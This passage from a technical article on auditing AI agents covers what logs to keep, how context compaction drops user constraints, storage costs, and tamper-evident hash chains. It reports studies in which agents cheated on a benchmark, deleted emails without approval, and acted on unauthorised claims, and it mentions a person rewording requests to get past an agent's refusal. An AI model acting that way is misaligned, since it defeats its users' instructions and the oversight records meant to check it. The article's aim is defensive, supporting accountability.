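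Retries can look even more redundant. Suppose the agent asks the bank to pay a refund, gets no reply and sends an identical request. If both requests reached the bank, the customer may have received the money twice. A log that merges the two requests would hide the most likely cause of the double payment.

Recorded refusals can affect who is held responsible. Suppose an agent twice refuses to pay a refund that breaks company policy, and an employee rewords the request each time until the agent agrees. Only the last attempt moves money, but the refusals suggest that the employee worked around a safeguard. If they are removed from the record, the payment looks like an ordinary mistake by the agent.

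A blocked attempt also has no outside effect, so a rule modelled on LogGC might discard it as a dead end. But the error message usually enters the model's context and can affect its next action, as when the email agent reworded its blocked draft. Under a causality-preserving rule, that influence is grounds for keeping the blocked attempt, but only if the log links the error message to the next model call.

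It is probably safer to keep all such events. Hossain and colleagues similarly merged only reads, writes and loads, and kept every event in which a program started or someone renamed a file. An agent's log could merge identical reads but keep all retries, refusals, blocked calls and approvals. This should take little extra storage unless the agent gets stuck in a loop, in which case the log could store the repeated content once and keep the time and result of each attempt.

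### Keeping only some runs

Developers can also reduce storage by keeping a sample of whole traces. In head sampling, the software decides at the start of each run whether to keep it, usually at random. This takes little computation and gives a fair picture of typical behaviour, but it breaks links between runs. If the software keeps each run with probability p, the chance of keeping both the session that wrote the false note and the session that paid the refund is p², or 1% at a sampling rate of 10%. Sampling by customer would keep or drop both sessions together, raising the chance to 10%. Xu and colleagues rejected sampling for security logs because it does not account for causal relations.

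In tail sampling, the software waits until a run ends before deciding whether to keep its trace. It might keep runs that produced an error, took unusually long or cost a lot. This catches many more obvious failures than a random sample of the same size, but the software has to hold each trace until the run finishes, which may take days for a long task.

Keeping only the runs that reported errors loses the failures that produced none, and investigators often need those runs. In the refund example, the agent saved the note and later paid the refund without an error, so the software would have counted both sessions as successes and discarded them.

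Discarding successful runs also removes the basis for comparison. Zhang and colleagues' filter, for example, needs successful runs to learn from, and a company could not use an archive containing only failures to estimate how often its agents fail.

A more useful rule would keep every run that moved money, sent a message or wrote to memory, along with a random sample of the rest. This would preserve both sessions in the refund example. The company could also use the sample to estimate how many harmful runs fall outside those three categories. If a 1% sample contained three harmful runs, there would be roughly 3 / 0.01 = 300 among all the remaining runs, although an estimate based on three cases would be very uncertain.

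## Replacing the record with a summary

Deletion, thinning and sampling leave at least some of the original records unchanged, whereas a summary replaces them with new text. Agents already produce summaries through compaction, and these may become a company's only account of a run if the company deletes the original messages to save space or its software prunes them.

### How compaction works

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied compaction in OpenCode, an open-source program that runs coding agents. The usual process has four steps:

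1. After each reply from the model, the software counts the tokens (short pieces of text) in the context. It starts compaction when the count reaches a threshold, usually 90–95% of the context window.
2. It asks a model, normally the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far. OpenCode's prompt asks what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next. It also asks for important decisions and for any user requests or constraints "that should persist".
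3. The software starts a fresh context with the system instructions, the summary and a request to continue. Some systems also keep the latest exchange word for word. The other messages, tool results and reasoning leave the context.
4. When the context fills up again, the software summarises the old summary together with the newer messages.

Let Mₜ be the summary from compaction t, and Hₜ the messages since the previous compaction. Leaving aside any text that the software always keeps word for word,

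Mₜ = C(Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ),

where C is the compactor, meaning the model and prompt that produce the summary. The third summary can draw on the start of the run only through the first two. If the first summary omits a rule, later ones will lack it too unless someone repeats it. Long tasks go through this many times. With a threshold of 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times.

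### Different histories, same summary

Hiding fields made the two traces in each of Zhu and Pu's matched pairs identical. Chai, Wang and colleagues show in *KVMEM* (2026) that two different histories can also produce the same summary. For example, the summary "A manager promised the customer a refund" could come from a history in which a manager made that promise or from one in which the customer only claimed that a manager did.

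Such pairs must exist whenever summaries are shorter than histories. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible histories of n tokens but only Vᵏ possible summaries of k tokens, so on average Vⁿ⁻ᵏ histories share each summary. Most of those histories are gibberish, and a good compactor is designed to merge only histories whose differences don't matter. But, as with thinning, this relies on a guess about which differences an investigation will need.

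A company that drops a field from the record knows what is missing and can work out beforehand which questions it will no longer be able to answer. When a language model summarizes the record instead, the omissions vary from one summary to the next, so the company can only estimate the losses by testing.

### Which instructions disappear

Salle and colleagues measured these losses in 44 real sessions in which people directed a coding agent. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, then judged whether an agent could still identify each one from the next summary alone. The summaries preserved about 81%, or about 75% according to a judge from a different model family.

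Summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as a request to pause for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as an order to leave a file alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that the model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a record of what it must not do. An agent can also recover many feature requirements from the code it has already written, whereas an order to leave a file alone usually exists only in the conversation. These losses are bad for audits because investigators need process instructions and scope exclusions to judge whether the agent had permission to act as it did.

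Repeated compaction seems to make the problem worse. In the ProgramBench benchmark, agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, which they received once at the start. The first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this rise may come from the mix of models, since GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often and also dropped the most rules, 2.73 per summary compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why they began. An investigator with only a late summary might wrongly conclude that nobody had told the agent not to cheat.

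Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, report much heavier losses. Their test suite, ConPACT, covers side constraints, which limit how an agent may do a task without changing its goal. They wrote 15 constraints and inserted each into the first user message of 50 long conversations in each of three settings (chat, tool use and research). After one compaction, the summaries retained 17% of the constraints on average.

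The gap between 17% and 81% probably has several causes. ConPACT excludes feature requirements, which were the largest group in the coding sessions and the one summaries kept most often. But those summaries still kept about 64% of process instructions and 63% of scope exclusions, so the mix of constraints explains only part of the gap. Placement may explain more, because ConPACT typically states each constraint once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of largely unrelated conversation. With only 10,000 tokens, the best retention rates in the tool-use setting were around 90%.

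However, Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints from people's real requests for software changes, and no compactor kept more than 28.6% of them. This suggests that the compactors themselves are responsible. Most of them used openly available models, some quite small, whereas the coding sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model in ConPACT, kept 98% of constraints in its best case and 6.7% in its worst. Neither average can therefore replace a test of the compactor a company uses.

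An agent can cause harm when a summary omits a constraint. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced unapproved deletions to 13 sessions, so an agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its context.

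The proposed remedy is a small model that reads only the user's messages and keeps a separate list of constraints, which the software attaches to each summary. The list retained more than 90% of the constraints in all three settings. The list is also worth storing in the audit trail because it's short and covers the instructions that ordinary summaries are most likely to lose.

### Losing track of who made a claim

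Agents with long-term memory also use consolidation, in which a model turns past interactions into lasting notes. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call authority collapse, where a note keeps a claim but omits the limits on how the agent may use it. The false note in the refund example is one case, because it recorded a customer's claim as a fact.

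Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of histories to test for authority collapse. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but the user stated it in only one. In the other, it came only from a source that could not authorise the later action, such as a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven language models and found authority collapse in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining combination avoided it only because it omitted all 350 claims that the user had not made.

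The figure of 48 counts the combinations in which the failure occurred at least once, not how often it occurred. On average, the notes omitted 74.0% of the claims from sources without authority, kept 17.8% but gave them more authority than the source allowed, and kept only 8.2% with the proper limits. The notes therefore overstated the authority of about two-thirds of the claims they kept (17.8 / 26.0).

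Such notes can mislead both agents and investigators. When Zhan and colleagues gave models notes with no source given, the models took the requested action in 50.3% of the cases where the source did not permit it and in 49.4% of those where the user had authorised it. Neither the models nor an investigator with only the note could tell the cases apart.

For each note, a model picked the message that best supported it, and software then assigned an authority label based on that message's source: "authorised" for the user, "attested" for the assistant and "unendorsed" for a tool. In a test of the whole process, from writing the note to acting on it, the labels reduced unauthorised actions from 59 in 350 cases to none. Agents completed 140 authorised tasks with the labels and 139 without them. Mentioning the source in the note's wording worked much less well in a separate test, where it reduced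 unauthorised actions from 50.3% to 40.5%.

Labels cannot restore claims that a note omitted. For an audit, storing a link to the supporting message as well as the label would be better, so that investigators can read the message and decide for themselves what it authorised.

A summary can also attribute an instruction to the user when it came from somewhere else. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) found this in several widely used coding agents.

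### Plans that look like facts

Summaries can also contain statements with no support in the history. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from agent systems and found that 21 of them include a request for decisions or next steps. The compactor therefore writes plans in the same document as its account of what happened. Min and Chen examined 667 summaries from an agent that used simulated apps, and had another model check whether each of the 26,881 entries had a source in the tool outputs or the previous summary.

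| Part of the summary | Entries without a source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Pending requests from the user | 86.1% |

These figures are upper bounds, because the checking model was strict. It also didn't count the user's original instruction as a source, which probably explains part of the 86.1%. Most entries without a source were still correct (90.6%, compared with 92.2% of those with a source).

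But the incorrect ones can do serious damage. In one task, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend with film titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as a task to send the friend the film list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend had not asked for. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the agent caused harm by carrying out a specific summary entry. Language models annotated the runs, and many of the failures came from the same few scenarios. If the summary were the only surviving record, an investigator would see an agent following its instructions correctly and might blame the user.

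### The case for summaries

The main advantage of a summary is that people can read it. A few paragraphs can introduce an investigator to a run that would take days to read in full.

Agents often work just as well from summaries. In tests by Salle and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 achieved similar scores whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could open did not clearly improve results. Min and Chen found that compaction could also save money. With their filter for unsupported entries, agents used 12–46% fewer tokens than with the full history in three of four settings, and 6.9% more in the fourth.

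There were exceptions. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 on a benchmark of reproducing research papers when it compacted late, but only 0.38 when it compacted earliest. In one of Min and Chen's tests, an agent solved 84.1% of tasks with its full history and 76.8% with ordinary summaries. Chai and colleagues stored old context so that software could automatically restore it when relevant, and the share of programming tasks solved rose from 43.8% to 48.4%. Automatic retrieval may explain why they saw a gain and the team that used a saved file did not, although the two teams also used different models and tasks.

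Even where scores hold up, they are a poor guide to whether a summary is good enough for an audit. In the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used, the goal stays the same and the agent can reread its own files. Dropping a rule from the summary lowers the agent's score only if the test penalises breaking that rule.

Summaries can also reduce the amount of personal data stored. A summary of the refund session doesn't need to repeat the customer's address or the full text of the complaint. But summaries are not anonymous by default. More than half of the entries in Min and Chen's sample were exact identifiers, which for a customer-service agent would probably include names and order numbers. Removing them would improve privacy but make it harder to match the summary to other records.

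### Keeping the originals behind the summary

Most of these benefits come from having a summary to read and don't require deleting the original record. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* shows how to check a summary while the originals are still available. Min and Chen's method splits the summary into entries, retrieves the tool outputs most relevant to them, and has a model estimate whether each entry has a source. It then deletes the entries that seem to have none and leaves the rest unchanged. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points.

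The method does not archive the originals or link entries to them. A developer could save the outputs it retrieves as source references, but would need to do some sorting because the method pools them for the whole summary. Min and Chen also note that in a session with several user messages, the earlier messages would have to count as sources. Otherwise the filter could delete some of the constraints an auditor needs.

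*Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) describes a system that keeps the originals permanently and shortens only the copy it sends to the model. For each field, the system keeps the exact value, replaces it with a summary or a pointer, or leaves it out. Before following a pointer, it checks the stored item's identity, version and checksum, and it uses the exact value if it cannot verify them. It also rejects any summary that lacks a required field, exceeds the length limit or cannot be traced to its source.

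Even with the originals, joining all the messages in order may not reproduce what the model received at each step. Zheng and Yang found that in 80% of the sessions on a service they operate, something such as compaction, a shortened tool result or an edit had altered the earlier context, so the joined messages would give the wrong context for later steps. TrajectoryDB, their proposed database, has a query for earlier context that is meant for such cases.

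Suppose an agent deletes a file that the user had told it to leave alone. An investigator finds the instruction in the first two stored summaries but not in the third. The context just before the third compaction still contains the instruction, so that compaction removed it. The loss is a likely cause if the agent deleted the file after that compaction, but if it deleted the file earlier, it ignored an instruction that was still in its context. An investigator with only the final summary could not tell which had happened.

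*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes keeping a small record of each compaction. The record lists the identifiers and user constraints that the summary kept or dropped, and includes a pointer to the full transcript and a hash of it. In the paper's prototype, the record averaged 530 bytes, not counting the transcript. Software can check identifiers by matching text, but it needs a model to recognise a constraint that the summary reworded.

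Shah and Kathrotia tested the records on 120 simulated runs with planted faults. With all the proposed records, including those for memory, tool calls and other steps, their system identified the step where the fault began in 98.3% of runs. Without the comparisons of content before and after each rewrite, accuracy fell to 83.3%, a difference of 18 runs, which is close to the 20 in which they had planted a compaction fault. Without the links between pieces of content, accuracy fell to 48.3%. They designed both the faults and the records, so real failures would probably be harder to trace.

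### What makes a summary checkable

A summary should have four additions if people are to check it later. For the note in the refund example, they might look like this:

| Addition | In the refund example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference for each entry | A link from the promised refund to the customer's email, labelled "unendorsed" | Read the original claim and see who made it |
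| Exact identifiers | The order number and the version of the customer's record, copied without rewording | Find the same items in other logs |
| Author | The model and version that wrote the note, the prompt it used and the time | Find other notes by a compactor that proves unreliable |
| Hash of what it replaced | A hash of all the messages that went into the note | Confirm that a recovered transcript is the right one |

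With these additions, an investigator can check what a summary contains. To find what it left out, the investigator needs either the originals or a separate list of constraints from before the compaction.

The references also stop working once the originals are gone, so Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping any messages that fed into an agent's memory for as long as that memory exists.

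## What complete histories cost to store

A company that keeps the original messages behind an agent's memory may have to store them for years. The cost depends heavily on how the agent's framework, the software library it is built with, saves its history. Many frameworks save the same text repeatedly, so their default records are much larger than a complete history needs to be.

### Measuring what a run leaves behind

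For *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues measured the files that eight agent frameworks left on disk. They did 1,061 runs, nearly all in a fresh sandbox so they could trace every new file to one run. In the main experiment, each framework used the same model and tools to do ten tasks, three times each. Each task consisted of five questions about ten documents totalling 600 KB.

Four of their measures matter most here:

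- Retained bytes: everything a run adds to the disk, including hidden logs and databases.
- Duplication factor: the total content divided by the unique content. A factor of 2 means that the average byte is stored twice.
- Growth exponent: the α in S ∝ T^α, where S is the storage used and T is the number of rounds in the run. If α = 1, doubling the run doubles the storage. If α = 2, it quadruples it.
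- Reconstructability score: 0 if the run left nothing, 1 if it left data that nobody can divide into model calls, 2 if the calls are separate but some tool results are incomplete, and 3 if there is an exact record of the whole conversation.

Duplication is easy to miss. A check of the raw files gave a duplication factor of 1.01 for one LangGraph database that stored its content about twelve times. Databases split long texts across pages, and file formats rewrite some characters, so the copies don't match byte for byte. Yu and colleagues had to extract the text before comparing it.

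To confirm the scores of 3, they recorded 194 model calls separately and rebuilt the same conversations from the stored files. Every message, tool call and result matched. But a record that scores 3 may still lack information an audit needs. The rebuilding relied on the separate recording to show where each call began and ended, and three of the six frameworks with this score kept the agent's standing instructions in program code instead of in the record.

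### Saving the whole history every round

Suppose an agent reads a 2 KB status file once a round for 200 rounds. If the software appends each reading to a log, it stores 2 × 200 = 400 KB, or 0.4 MB. If it instead saves the whole history after every round, it stores 2 KB, then 4 KB, and so on up to 400 KB:

2 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 2 × (200 × 201) / 2 = 40,200 KB ≈ 40 MB.

Both methods preserve the same 200 readings, but re-saving takes 100 times as much space, and the space it needs grows with the square of the number of rounds.

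When Yu and colleagues ran this task, LangGraph stored 323 MB on average, eight times the calculated amount. The calculation assumes one save per round and counts only the file's text. LangGraph saves a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state, after every step, and a round has several steps because the model requests the file, receives it and replies. Each checkpoint also contains the earlier questions, replies and metadata. These differences probably explain most of the gap, though the study gives no breakdown. In a separate test, LangGraph's storage rose from 3.2 to 7.4 times the size of the tool results when the model requested its files one at a time instead of together.

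Measured storage growth was somewhat below quadratic in three frameworks that repeatedly save the full history, with exponents of 1.74 for LangGraph, 1.88 for LlamaIndex and 1.95 for AutoGen. LangGraph's storage only about doubled between 100 and 200 rounds, possibly because it consolidates old checkpoints. OpenAI's Agents SDK, which adds each message once, had an exponent of 0.73.

Deleting all but the newest snapshot reduced LlamaIndex's storage at 200 rounds from 56 MB to 645 KB. This is safe only if compaction has not removed earlier messages from the newest snapshot.

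Storage also grows faster if an agent continues one conversation across many tasks. In LangGraph, ten identical tasks took up 5.8 MB when each had its own thread, but 95.2 MB when they shared one. A customer-service agent that keeps one long thread per customer would be closer to the higher figure.

### What the eight frameworks kept

| Framework | Stored per task | Duplication factor | Reconstructability | After removing repeated content |
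|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 5.10 MB | 12.8 | 3 | 0.50 MB |
| AutoGen | 2.49 MB | 8.4 | 3 | 0.07 MB |
| InfiAgent | 2.12 MB | 1.8 | 3 | 0.36 MB |
| Agno | 1.15 MB | 2.5 | 3 | 0.06 MB |
| LlamaIndex | 0.93 MB | 4.2 | 3 | 0.09 MB |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.33 MB | 1.6 | 3 | 0.07 MB |
| CrewAI | 0.32 MB | 1.5 | 1 | 0.05 MB |
| SmolAgents | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Among the frameworks that stored anything and answered every question correctly, LangGraph used 15.7 times as much space as CrewAI. But CrewAI is a poor model for an audit trail, because nobody can reconstruct the conversation from what it stores. OpenAI's Agents SDK kept a full history using only about 0.01 MB more than CrewAI.

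The differences come from the frameworks themselves as well as from how the agents behaved. Yu and colleagues also fed one scripted run, with identical messages and tool results, through the seven frameworks that store data, and the largest record was 6.7 times the size of the smallest.

They then changed LangGraph to keep only its newest checkpoint. This cut storage from 5.10 MB to 0.31 MB per task, while accuracy and the reconstructability score stayed the same. At 10,000 tasks a day, daily storage would fall from 51 GB to 3.1 GB. Some of the extra data has other uses, such as recovering an interrupted workflow.

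These results describe particular versions of the frameworks with their documented settings, and the main tasks required agents to reread documents, which encourages duplication. But records of real work vary even more in size. Across 108 sets of results that developers submitted to a public software-repair benchmark, the average record per task ranged from 6.6 KB to 10.6 MB. Developers who published more data did not solve noticeably more tasks.

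Yu and colleagues also measured a system that a company uses to prepare supply-chain quotes. It had stored 442 MB for eight tasks. The median task took up 715 KB, but one left 131 MB, of which only 2.6 MB was finished work. The mean was about 55 MB, 77 times the median, so a company that planned its storage around a typical task would quickly run out of space. Eight tasks is a very small sample, but the operator reported a similar average for the whole system, about 56 GB over roughly 1,000 rounds of work.

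### Storing each piece of content once

A content-addressed store removes repeated text without removing events. Suppose a 60 KB refund policy appears in four places in an agent's log, taking up 240 KB. The store saves the text once, under its hash, and puts the 32-byte hash in each of the four places. The total falls to 60 KB plus 128 bytes. An investigator can use the hash in any of those places to retrieve the exact text, then recompute the hash to check it. Every event keeps its own time and links.

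Changing one word of the policy would add another 60 KB, unless the store splits texts into smaller pieces and saves only the pieces that changed.

In tests on seven frameworks, such a store made the records 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller. All 310 files passed the checks after restoration, and the reconstructability scores did not change. AutoGen's records shrank the most because it repeats messages exactly. LangGraph's checkpoints differ slightly from step to step, so the store kept many near-copies. Ordinary compression would shrink LangGraph's 5.10 MB to about 0.04 MB, but an investigator would have to decompress the whole archive before reading any of it. That may be acceptable for old, rarely opened records. Shared storage also complicates deletion, because several histories may share the same piece of text.

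### A year of records

A company that keeps every record for a year always holds 365 days of data after the first year. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage in US regions at $0.000027397 per GiB (about 1.07 GB) per hour, or about $0.24 per GiB per year. Archive storage costs about $0.0144 per GiB per year.

| Daily volume at 10,000 tasks or rounds | Data held | Standard storage, per year | Archive storage, per year |
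|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 GB (LangGraph, newest checkpoint only) | 1.1 TB | $250 | $15 |
| 51 GB (LangGraph, default) | 18.6 TB | $4,200 | $250 |
| 560 GB (average of the quoting system) | 204 TB | $46,000 | $2,700 |

These estimates leave out request and retrieval fees, backup copies, and the hashes and signatures that protect a record from tampering. At the $0.015 per GB per month listed in Cloudflare's *Pricing*, the 51 GB case would cost about $3,400. Even the wasteful default therefore costs about a tenth of a cent per task.

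Cheaper storage classes come with conditions that can cancel the saving. According to AWS's *Amazon S3* price list, its infrequent-access class charges for at least 128 KB per object. Saving each 2 KB piece in a content-addressed store as a separate object would mean paying for 64 times the actual data, so the store should pack small pieces together. Some archive classes also charge for a minimum of 90 or 180 days, even if the customer deletes the data sooner.

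Companies that buy their own disks face rising prices. Shanklin (2026) reports in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* that demand from AI data centres has doubled the price of both solid-state and hard drives. Kovar (2026) reports in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* that the storage company NetApp raised prices for its hard-drive systems by up to 40% that autumn. If cloud prices doubled too, the 51 GB case would still cost less than $9,000 a year.

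### Searching and reading the records

Searching records can cost more than storing them. In an AWS example, a customer with a search index of 500 million entries pays $176.52 a month for storage and $1,045.88 for queries. The example assumes 10 million queries a month, which might suit a popular product but not an audit archive. At the same rate, 10,000 queries would cost about a dollar, although the customer would also have to pay to build the index.

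Reading the records will probably cost more than storing them. LangGraph's reduced record of 0.31 MB is about 78,000 tokens, at roughly four bytes per token. If a language model reviewed all 10,000 runs every day, it would read about 283 billion tokens a year. Even at an assumed $0.10 per million tokens, that would cost about $28,000, more than 100 times the cost of storing the same records. People read more slowly than models, and at an assumed $50 an hour, the $4,200 cost of storing a year of default LangGraph records would pay for 84 hours of an investigator's time.

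Money spent on organising records may therefore save more than money spent on shrinking them. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a paper about agents that develop trading strategies, tested the effect of organising records from 44 runs. A language model had the same number of lookups each time to find specific pieces of evidence. It found all of the evidence when the files were organised by stage and linked to each other, but only 43.2% when the same files were not. The organised records also allowed a replay of the decisions in all 44 runs, while the unorganised ones allowed none. The test covers one system whose designers chose the organisation, so other auditors may see smaller gains.

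### Running the agent again instead

Databases can often work out lineage on request instead of storing it, because running the same query on the same data gives the same result. The equivalent for an agent would be to store its instructions and rerun it after an incident.

But a model can reply differently to the same prompt, even with the same settings and random seed, as *CoRun* (2026) points out. One cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch affects the order of addition. *BlockLock* (2026) describes how this can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, after which the rest of the reply continues from a different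 token.

Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, ran the same coding agent on the same 100 tasks five times, with the model's randomness setting at zero. It solved between 71 and 76 of them. Small differences also add up over a long run. The 131 MB quoting task involved 184 model calls. If each call had a 99% chance of producing an identical reply, independently of the others, the chance of repeating the whole run would be

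0.99¹⁸⁴ ≈ 16%.

Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the server. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes low-level routines from Thinking Machines Lab that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, a small model gave identical output 1,000 times in a row, but the server lost about 61.5% of its throughput. Another team later reduced the loss to about 34%. Newer methods, including BlockLock and the one in *LLM-42* (2026), reduce the loss by ensuring reproducible output only for requests that need it, such as safety audits.

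This selective approach suits planned tests better than incidents. A rerun can match the original only if both used the reproducible mode, so a company would have to use that mode for every run that might later matter. Storing the replies is almost certainly cheaper, at a fraction of a cent per task.

The model may also have changed or disappeared. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) argues that because providers change their models, running an agent again is "a new experiment, not a reproduction". The records and web pages that the agent read may have changed too. If the agent has live tools, running it again could pay the same refund twice.

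*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes a live rerun from a controlled replay, in which investigators supply a frozen environment or fixed rules for answering tool calls. Playing back the old tool results in order is not enough, because the agent may make different tool calls the second time. A controlled replay also requires stored records, so it cannot replace keeping them.

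### Which parts can be recreated

Replay can still reduce how much a company stores. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that records every reply from a model or tool and looks it up by the hash of the request. During a replay, ordinary code rebuilds the agent's state and its requests, and the system answers each request with the recorded reply instead of calling the model again. The company therefore has to store the replies but not the many intermediate states.

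Yu and colleagues divide stored data into four types, which helps in deciding what can be discarded. They did not measure how many bytes each type takes up.

| Type | In the refund example | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The model's reply and its request to pay | The exact text, since a rerun may differ |
| Observations | The customer's record as the agent read it | The exact text, or a reference to a version that nobody can change or delete |
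| Derivations | A checkpoint, or a prompt that code assembled from stored messages | The inputs and the version of the code |
| Duplicates | The fourth copy of the refund policy | A hash that points to the first copy |

The paper counts summaries as derivations, but a company should keep a summary written by a language model, just as it would keep a decision, because running compaction again could produce different text.

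Even ordinary code may fail to recreate its own results if, for example, it reads the current time. ActiveGraph's rules forbid this, but the system detects violations only during a strict replay, which compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. A company that plans to discard derivations should do a strict replay soon after each run, while it still has the originals to fall back on.

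## Detecting altered, deleted and missing records

A company with a complete history can still lose a dispute if the other side suspects that someone edited it. Tamper-evident storage lets people detect such edits, though it does not prevent them. It uses the same kind of hashes that identify texts in a content-addressed store. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a 32-byte value, and even a tiny change to the input produces a very different value. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

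### A chain of five events

In a hash chain, each event's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).

Here H is the hash function, eᵢ is the i-th event, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose a refund run leaves five events, each stored with its hash:

1. The agent reads the customer's file.
2. The agent asks a supervisor to approve a $450 refund.
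3. The supervisor refuses.
4. The agent requests the payment anyway.
5. The payments system sends $450.

If someone changes "refuses" to "approves" in event 3, anyone who recomputes its hash will get a value that differs from the stored h₃. Overwriting h₃ with the new value causes a mismatch at event 4 instead, because h₄ was computed from the old h₃. Removing event 3 also causes a mismatch, because recomputing h₄ from h₂ and event 4 gives a different value.

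But a person who can rewrite the whole file can change event 3 and recompute h₃, h₄ and h₅ to keep the chain consistent. Hiding the payment is even easier, because after events 4 and 5 are deleted, the first three still form a valid chain. The agent then appears to have stopped when the supervisor refused. An investigator can detect the deletion only if someone else holds h₄ or h₅.

| Change | Check of the chain alone | Check against an outside copy of h₅ |
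|---|---|---|
| Edit event 3 | Fails | Fails |
| Remove event 3 | Fails | Fails |
| Edit event 3 and recompute h₃ to h₅ | Passes | Fails |
| Remove events 4 and 5 | Passes | Fails |

An outside copy of h₃ would not have exposed the missing payment, so the copy has to be recent. A short test in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) confirmed that the system caught changes to an entry's timestamp, tool or other fields, but not the deletion of the last entries, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a simple remedy in which an outside witness regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash.

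A hash chain can also lose entries from its end without an attacker. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent may use a tool and adds each decision to a hash chain. With the database set to confirm entries before saving them to disk, five crashes erased seven decisions that the service had already sent out. All five chains still passed verification because they had lost only their last entries.

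### Proving that one event is in the log

A hash chain is an inefficient way to prove that a single event belongs to a long log, because the checker has to work forward from that event to the latest hash. In a log of 1,048,576 events, checking the first would require the hashes of the other 1,048,575, or about 34 MB, even if the chain were built only from the events' hashes.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the events in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value, the root, remains. For four events with hashes a, b, c and d,

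root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)).

To prove that the third event is in the log, a company supplies the event and an inclusion proof, which here consists of the hashes d and H(a ‖ b). The checker hashes the event to get c, combines c with d, combines the result with H(a ‖ b), and compares the final hash with a trusted copy of the root. The checker does not need to see any other event. Doubling the number of events adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 events needs 20 hashes, or 20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

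Much of this work goes back to Schneier and Kelsey, who in 1999 studied logs on machines that an intruder might take over. In their design, the machine protects each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. An intruder finds only the current key and can use it to forge new entries, but not to alter earlier ones undetected.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes how to detect tampering by an untrusted log server. Auditors challenge the server to prove that particular events are still present and that the current log extends the one they saw before. The protection depends on auditors issuing these challenges. With a Merkle-style tree, the work of each proof grows only with the logarithm of the log's length, and the prototype handled more than 1,750 events a second.

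### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, apply these methods to AI agents. Their system records eight fields for each action:

| Field | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| Intent | The payment that the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | The rule checked, its version and the verdict |
| Human approval | The supervisor, the time and the request shown |
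| Execution | The exact command sent to the payments system |
| Effects | The payment system's reply |
| Context provenance | The sources the agent used, with their hashes |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools |
| Delegation provenance | Who passed the task to the agent, and with what authority |

The model's reasoning is deliberately absent, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. The recorder keeps payloads apart from the records, which contain only their hashes, and can encrypt each payload with its own key. It links the records in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree from every 100 of them. If Mₜ is the root of batch t, the recorder computes

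Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

and publishes Rₜ on a public blockchain, a step known as anchoring. Because each Rₜ covers the one before, removing a whole batch breaks the sequence.

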